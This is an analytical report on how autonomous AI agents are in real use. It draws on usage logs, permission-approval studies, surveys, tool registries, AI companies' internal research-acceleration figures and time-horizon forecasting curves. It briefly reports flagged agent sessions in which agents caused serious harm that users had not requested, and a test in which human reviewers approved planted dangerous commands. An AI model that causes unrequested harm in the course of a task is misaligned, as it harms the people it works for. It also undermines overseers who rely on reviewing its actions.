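The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls, which Claude classified from their context. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

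The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, for example when an agent moderated messages from people who weren't directing it. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work later in systems Anthropic can't access, and the figure doesn't count that review.

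Human involvement was also lower on the most complex tasks. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

The 0.8% is the share of individual calls that were irreversible actions, so the share of jobs with at least one could be much higher. If these actions were spread evenly and a job took 100 calls, the chance that it included at least one would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain agents, such as those that send email all day, so the real share of jobs is likely lower than that. Anthropic can't calculate it without linking calls into jobs.

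Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while agents retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The company couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it thinks many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

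### Testing the deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from these logs that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they get. It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Inside the company, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

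The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a task would take a person. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which isn't far from 42 minutes. The 45-second median is much shorter, but that may only mean that most requests are small, such as changing one line, and not that users are holding the agent back.

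The smooth growth doesn't rule out a sudden improvement in capability, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average and users don't all switch models on the day of a release. Claude Code itself was also changing daily.

Model speed also complicates the trend. Anthropic sells a fast version of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up the whole turn, a 45-minute turn would shrink to 18 minutes, and the agent would seem less autonomous despite doing the same job. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns, while a model that reasons for longer before each step would lengthen them.

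The internal figures are more useful because they cover success as well as autonomy. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, so staff may have intervened less because the models had improved. Capability and autonomy would then have risen together, and the gap between them might not have changed.

A proper test would keep the model fixed, give it more freedom and check whether the work got worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer. It reports that users approved 97% of agents' requests for permission to act. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

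A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent's requests were safe or that nobody was reading them. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap between them and the automated check is very large.

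Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents run for longer.

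Still, agents do seem able to handle more autonomy than they are given for routine coding actions. They can take many more of these actions without a person's approval, and harm doesn't obviously increase. But this requires something else to check the actions, so how much autonomy an agent can handle depends partly on its architecture.

The change also makes Anthropic's later data harder to compare with its earlier data. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps. Any later rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect the new default rather than growing trust. Even before the new default, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

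### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change. The paper doesn't continue the earlier data series on turn length or approvals.

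Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from users who seemed to be novices at the task typically led to about 5 actions, and prompts from those who seemed to be experts led to about 12. This gap appeared in every kind of work, so it doesn't just reflect experts choosing bigger jobs. Someone who knows exactly what result they want can write an instruction that keeps an agent working for longer.

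These figures leave out non-interactive use, where a script or schedule starts the agent and perhaps nobody watches it. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. Agents probably also have the most autonomy there, so the follow-up may miss the cases that matter most to a forecaster.

### Agents across OpenAI's departments

Another way to look for an overhang is to compare people who use similar models under different conditions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses Codex records from June 2026 to compare OpenAI's own staff with users in other organisations and with individual customers.

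| | OpenAI staff | Users in other organisations | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all output from Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions for a workflow that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what the models can do, because usage differs among places where the same model is available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues who can show them how to use agents. Other workers have to get permissions and security approval, and their agents may not have access to the necessary files.

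This is stronger evidence of an overhang than the length of turns in Claude Code. But the study measures how much people use agents and doesn't check the quality of the work. OpenAI's staff also do unusual jobs, and the paper says they don't represent a typical organisation.

Within OpenAI, agents spread from engineering to every other department. In January 2026, Codex accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use, while lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. Use in the departments that adopted it later reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average lawyer or recruiter was above 85% by June. The median person's combined output from Codex and ChatGPT had grown 13-fold since November in the legal department and 32-fold in customer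 support.

An agent used in a legal department may be doing other kinds of work. OpenAI reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of its business staff's use of Codex, so some of the spread of agents beyond programmers consists of other people starting to program. The rest of the staff's use included writing documents, analysing data and coordinating work, which is evidence that agents are useful outside software.

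Other organisations are much further behind. In firms with good data on job titles, the average legal user produced only 1.9% of their AI output with Codex, yet Codex accounted for 17.6% of legal users' combined AI output. The average is lower because it counts everyone equally, including people who never opened Codex, while a few heavy users dominate the total. For engineers, the figures were 26.8% and 88.3%.

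OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the number of legal staff using Codex each week at the company's business customers had grown 108-fold since February. Growth on that scale from a starting point close to zero can still leave most lawyers not using it.

Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long individual users' requests would take a person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of this rise could come from people using Codex more often. If 1 request in 100 is that large, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and someone who makes 50 has about a 39% chance. The share also includes users regardless of whether the agent completed their requests.

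Long-running use is still concentrated among a few people, even at OpenAI. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on June 11. Those at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock.

### What businesses let their agents do

OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs mostly describe people using general-purpose products. Many businesses build their own agents for a single process, and these look very different. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users.

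Of the 60 agent systems with available data, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Practitioners said reliability was their biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it mainly by restricting what the agents could do.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers restricted the agent to a sequence of tasks laid out in advance. One agent that handled insurance approvals for clinicians always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It completed each part by itself but couldn't change the plan. Another agent investigated software failures and wrote reports for engineers, but couldn't modify the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that was in an isolated environment where automated checks tested its work.

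The teams also preferred simple components, though 59% of surveyed systems used more than one model. Seventeen of the 20 teams relied on closed commercial models, and 14 used models without further training. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one had broken their agent. So agents at work don't automatically get better models, which could delay any effect of new releases on autonomy.

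Human checks were the most common method of evaluation. Of the 31 systems with answers on this, 74% used human checks, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. For an AI agent that handles insurance, for example, the first clear sign of a mistake may be a claim that loses money or a late approval for a patient.

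These results are hard to generalise from. With 60 answers, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, agent courses and conferences, and companies with failed projects had little reason to take part.

The survey is also a year old, a long time in this field, and its respondents were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. The 10-step limit may have loosened a great deal since then, or it may have lasted because insurance decisions are still slow to check. Repeating the survey would be a good way to find out whether autonomy is growing in ordinary businesses.

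### Autonomy and safety disclosure in 30 products

The AI Agent Index seems to contradict that picture, since Staufer and colleagues rated browser agents and many business agents in use as highly autonomous. Perplexity's Comet browser gives the user no easy way to redirect it partway through a task. HubSpot's business agents ask for approval by default, but they can run at level 5, where the user only observes, when a change in a customer database triggers them.

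Much of the difference comes from what each study includes. The Index included only products that were general-purpose, easy to set up, able to make at least three tool calls without help, and either popular or from a prominent developer. The hand-built insurance agent in Pan's interviews would fail several of these requirements. The Index describes what leading products allow but doesn't measure how autonomous a typical agent is or how customers configure theirs.

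For each product, the team looked for eight kinds of public information about safety, such as test results, protective measures and known incidents. The team found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Business agents had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%.

The two most autonomous kinds of agent had the least public information about safety, partly because large AI companies, which tend to publish more, make many of the chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one.

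Developers often test the model and say little about the agent built around it. Tests of the model alone miss any effects of the scaffold. Only four of the 30 products had safety documentation specific to the agent. Developers reported capability scores for nine products, but disclosed no internal safety results for 25 and gave no information about outside testing for 23.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because a company may run tests it never publishes. The team gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index also can't measure change over time, because the 2024 edition had different entry requirements.

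### Public tools for agents

Tool registries show change over time. Developers publish tools as MCP servers, programs that offer them to agents through the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. It divides them into tools that read information, tools that help with reasoning, and action tools, which change something by editing a file, sending an email or clicking a button.

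Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over those 16 months, largely because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, so developers have written many tools for reading data but mostly download the ones that act. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The download figures are rough. Stein found them for only 3,854 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. For example, installing a browser server with 18 tools for clicking and typing and 2 for reading pages would add 18 uses of action tools, even if the agent only read pages. A few popular browser servers could therefore account for much of the shift. The figures also leave out private tools and servers that companies host remotely.

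Even an accurate count wouldn't measure autonomy. An agent may have a tool for sending email, but the scaffold may still require a person to approve every message. Stein makes this distinction too. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites the shift towards action tools as a reason to examine which applications include approval steps.

AI is also helping to build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for explicit traces, such as a coding agent listed as a co-author, so the true share is probably higher. Some of the rise could come from coding agents labelling their work more often.

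Growth continued in 2026. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted 33,319 software projects related to the protocol on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Nearly half of them dated from January to June 2026. New projects peaked at 4,026 in March, compared with 2,144 in the busiest month of 2025. The numbers then fell, probably because the newest projects hadn't had time to gain the few followers, several contributors or 50 recorded changes the study required.

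The projects included tools for email, finance, biomedicine and law, although general tools for working with agents were by far the largest group. Projects about complying with the EU's AI Act were a small group but grew especially fast, from 3 before January 2026 to 307 after it.

Many published tools don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes an earlier project that collected 64,611 servers and used a team of agents to repair the ones that wouldn't run, but ended up with only 37,288 that researchers could test. *MCP-Eco* (2026) notes that earlier inventories don't link servers to the projects that adopt them. A registry can therefore double in size without giving agents at work any more useful tools.

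### How much of agents' work is software

These sources give very different answers to a simple question.

| Source | What it counts | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API sample | Tool calls | nearly 50% |
| Anthropic's follow-up | Claude Code sessions spent mainly on writing, fixing or testing code | 56% |
| Stein | Published tools | 67% |
| Stein | Server downloads | 90% |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed agents used in the technology sector | 48% |

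Much of the disagreement comes from using different units. If one coding agent makes 900 tool calls a day and nine office agents make 100 each, software accounts for half of the calls but only a tenth of the agents. Downloads exaggerate software's share further, because programmers are the most likely to install tools by hand. In Pan's survey, one agent could count towards several fields, so finance's 44% overlaps with technology's 48%.

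Changes within a single source are easier to interpret than differences between sources. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the combined share spent on data analysis and writing documents rose from about 10% to 20%. Along with the figures from OpenAI's departments, this is fairly good evidence that people are using agents for more kinds of office work.

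There is much less evidence that agents in those fields are becoming more autonomous. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions come overwhelmingly from software, and the Pan survey covers a single period. To find out whether lawyers and accountants come to trust agents as programmers have, researchers would have to track how often the same users check each step over time.

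## Figures from inside AI companies

AI companies are unusually well placed to study agents at work. Their staff give agents real research tasks, and the companies keep records and can often tell later whether the work succeeded. The results matter for forecasts because agents that speed up AI research could lead to more autonomous agents sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published internal figures in autumn 2026, which give very different impressions of how much agents can do alone.

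### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covered agents' success on research tasks from January to July. A November update with the same main title extended the figures to October. This table shows how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
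| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures come closer than most usage logs to measuring how much autonomy agents exercise, because they are based on whole tasks and include whether the work succeeded. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the lengths are estimates. To decide whether an agent had succeeded, OpenAI's September study used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges records of other agents' work. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. For example, if someone asked an agent to restart a failed experiment, later records might show whether the experiment ran.

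Because the classifier relies on known outcomes, it should be less easily misled than the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index, which overrated newer models' work when it looked finished. But the classifier also leaves out every task with an uncertain outcome. If it can settle 60 tasks out of 100 and finds that agents succeeded on 46% of them (about 28), the true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. The trend in the success rate is more reliable than its level, as long as the classifier leaves out similar tasks each month. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so their figures don't form a single series.

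Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with two more from a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
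| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Writing code for running models came last, although software is supposed to suit agents best. Such code has to be fast and work with many other systems, so passing a few tests may not be enough. The pattern is similar in broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

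### The effect of choosing what to delegate

OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give to agents, so the success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring training runs and half were writing inference code, the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68%.

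OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as its models improved. The September report gives some reason to think that this shift made the trend look better than it was. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, which had the two highest success rates in November. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each length band became harder too, the published figures would understate the agents' improvement.

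Researchers may also do the tasks themselves when they expect agents to fail. The 46% covers only tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to delegate, so agents might do much worse on a random sample of all the research department's two-to-four-hour tasks. To find out how much of the trend comes from better agents and how much from staff delegating better, OpenAI could publish the trend for one kind of task at a time, or occasionally assign tasks to agents at random.

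Agents are also more useful than their unassisted success rates suggest. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and saves five hours has still gained a lot. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix, so some of the help comes after the agent stops.

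The amount of agent work has grown much faster than the success rate. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. According to the Russian article, the figure in the November report was 5.7 per researcher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. These figures measure effort, so they include time and computing spent on bad ideas.

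Some of this work replaces requests to colleagues. OpenAI found that posts had declined in one of its main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong.

Agents rarely decide what to research. High-level planning made up a tiny share of their output in the September study. When OpenAI asked who came up with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another pretraining researcher still thought they were better than the models at picking promising ideas, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

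### What Google and Anthropic count

Google published less detail. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, because an agent can write all the code in a change while an engineer decides what the change should do and asks for revisions.

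In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The rise is remarkable, but the exact level needs an outside check before anyone puts much weight on it, because Claude models rated the work of other Claude models.

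It would be a mistake to rank the companies by these numbers, because the same work could make agents look more independent at one company than at another. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow program, the agent chooses an approach and carries it out, and the engineer corrects one error. Google would probably count the change among the 88% that needed a person, Anthropic might count the work as led by Claude, and OpenAI would presumably leave it out of its unassisted successes.

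Counting code is also problematic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that this increase implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

In a simple model, research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else a researcher does, so eight times the code with everything else unchanged gives about 2.8 times the output. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, as Kwa acknowledges. If the new code took twice as many lines to do the same work, the useful increase would be fourfold and output would only double. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. Even if the model is right, it measures how much agents help rather than how autonomous they are, since a researcher could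 get all of that help while approving every step.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

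METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier speed.

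A speed-up of this size would greatly affect time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the public index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. In an earlier Anthropic estimate, described in *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company's index rose by 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 afterwards. By the rule of thumb, the doubling time would have fallen from a little under four months to about two. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's index isn't on quite the same scale as the public one.

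The earlier estimate also depended heavily on where Anthropic split the data. When Anthropic put the break at Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5, the growth rate after it was 67.4 points a year, more than four times the rate before it. That figure rested mostly on one large improvement over two months, from Claude Mythos Preview. METR's 1.9 should depend less on any one model, because METR had data from a longer period and scores for several later models that Anthropic hadn't released.

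Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

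METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Those inputs could include things METR's statement doesn't cover, such as more staff. METR also says 1.9 could be too high because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

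Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. Users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. A company also can't move 12 times as fast unless all of its work speeds up that much. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

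Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. The speedup is therefore stronger evidence that agents are useful than that they are autonomous. It also suggests that forecasters should expect AI to affect the pace of AI research before agents are fully autonomous.

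### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic used its right to remove any non-public information and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

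Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and thought OpenAI had set a better standard.

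McCandlish's reason is a fair one for hiding training methods, but it is less convincing for results such as how often agents complete tasks of a given length without help, since OpenAI has published these for its own research. The redactions also make disagreements hard to resolve. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell which they would have chosen. The 1.9 figure is probably the best public estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, but the 80% share credited to AI deserves less confidence because readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

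In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have little way to check whether models have crossed such a threshold when the company that sets it also controls most of the evidence.

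### Google's steady trend

Google's October report seems to contradict METR's findings. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

Each company could be right about itself. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, and Google had less catching up to do. Anthropic's staff may also have given agents a larger role in research.

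A steady trend doesn't show that AI contributed nothing, either. METR would have been surprised by a marked acceleration, because research usually runs into diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing. If each improvement at Google was harder to find than the last, help from agents might have kept the rate constant. To test this, Google would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without agents, which is much harder than charting the index.

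OpenAI's figures fall between the two but closer to Google's. On its internal version of the index, leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, and the estimates use different versions of the index and cover different periods.

Google's account has also changed. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Without new figures from Google, it's hard to tell whether something changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was describing the same evidence more favourably. Forecasters who assume that every leading company has doubled its pace are generalising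 from Anthropic.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Naam argues from these internal records that benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

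Part of this gap comes from the benchmark figures, because Naam's longer ones depend on the same uncertain conversion from index scores as Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours. In METR's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. OpenAI's agents had newer models by October, so the right ratio is probably higher than 15, but it may be below 33.

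People's knowledge of the task could explain much of what remains. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, based task lengths on how long the tasks took people new to each project. People who already know the project may be up to ten times as fast.

With the full tenfold correction, the gaps shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4, which is seven to nine months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. With only a threefold correction, the gaps would still be 11 and 14. The correction also assumes that OpenAI estimated how long an insider would take, but OpenAI says only that it estimated how long a human would take. If the estimates are for a capable newcomer, they are already close to METR's definition, and much less of the gap disappears.

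### Ambiguous requests and broken tools

Unlike METR's test tasks, requests from researchers at work are sometimes unclear or impossible, and the tools an agent needs may fail. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

Small assumptions matter a lot here, because an 80% success rate leaves room for few failures. If 10% of requests are impossible for any agent, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 8:1. The next table uses METR's formula with k, the steepness of the curve, set to about 0.66, a value that roughly fits OpenAI's October results.

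| Requests that no agent could complete | Effect on the measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times shorter |
| 10% | 2.9 times shorter |
| 15% | 8 times shorter |
| 20% or more | No task is short enough to reach 80% |

If Google's 9 minutes is not corrected for impossible requests, and 10% of its requests were impossible, the corrected figure would be about 26 minutes. That correction and a tenfold timing difference could together explain nearly all of Naam's gap for Google. Naam has already corrected the OpenAI figure, but doing so accurately requires knowing whether the impossible share is nearer 5% or 15%.

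The standard for success probably differs as well. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. If OpenAI's records count a change as a failure when a colleague won't accept it, an 80% success rate on a benchmark that only runs tests could become 40% at work. If the same share of passing work were unacceptable at every task length, agents couldn't reach 80% even on one-minute tasks. However, the agents in that study were older and may have made mistakes that newer ones avoid.

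The internal figures still matter despite these corrections. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised cares about vague requests, broken tools and colleagues who reject bad code, so 16 minutes may well be a better guide than nine hours. But the corrections undermine the idea that METR must have mismeasured its tasks, since an agent could have a long horizon on clean tasks and a short one in an ordinary office.

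### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that the gap has grown, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. A fixed difference between insiders and newcomers can't explain that growth.

OpenAI's two published length bands allow a rough check over a longer period. If the typical task in each band takes about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives these horizons:

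| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend of a little over four months. Its level is also easier to reconcile with the benchmark. METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview is at least seven times as long, but the timing difference alone could explain a gap of that size. The 80% horizon barely grew and, at this rate, would take about a year and a half to double.

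The two rows differ because agents improved more on longer tasks. Success rose 2.7-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks and twofold on two-to-four-hour tasks, so the curve became flatter. This pattern would support Marcus's objection to 50% horizons, although METR's own tests had shown no sign of it at 80%.

This calculation is inconclusive because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes and would have doubled since March. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since Naam adjusted for impossible requests and this calculation doesn't. Naam's conclusion that growth was slow is more credible than this rough check alone, but a few percentage points can make a large difference there too.

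Changes in delegation could also flatten the curve. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them awkward two-hour jobs as well as easy ones, which would hold down the success rate in the shorter band even as the agents improve. OpenAI could check this by saving a few hundred of its March requests, with the code and tools as they were at the time, and running each new model on them.

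## Forecasting models and their record

Forecasting what agents will be able to do in 2028 requires choosing a curve and extending it past the last measurement. Several curves fit METR's time horizons about equally well so far, but their predictions for the next few years range from tasks that take humans a few weeks to tasks of any length.

### Four curves for the time horizon

Let H₀ be the current horizon, t the number of days from now and D the current doubling time. The simplest forecast is exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart:

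H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If every doubling is shorter than the previous one by a fraction s, the time needed for n doublings is

t = D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) ÷ s

If the first doubling takes 129 days (D) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (s), the first three take 129, 116 and 104 days, and an infinite number would take 1,290 days in total. Starting in April 2026, the horizon would become infinite in October 2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that an agent succeeds at least half the time, however long a task takes people.

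Another possibility is two exponential trends with a break between them. If the break comes at time b, when the horizon is B, then

H(t) = B × 2^((t − b) ÷ D₁) before the break, and B × 2^((t − b) ÷ D₂) after it

METR's chart looks roughly like this, with a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and three to five months since.

People who point out that no exponential lasts forever usually have a logistic curve in mind. It looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling L:

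H(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ D))

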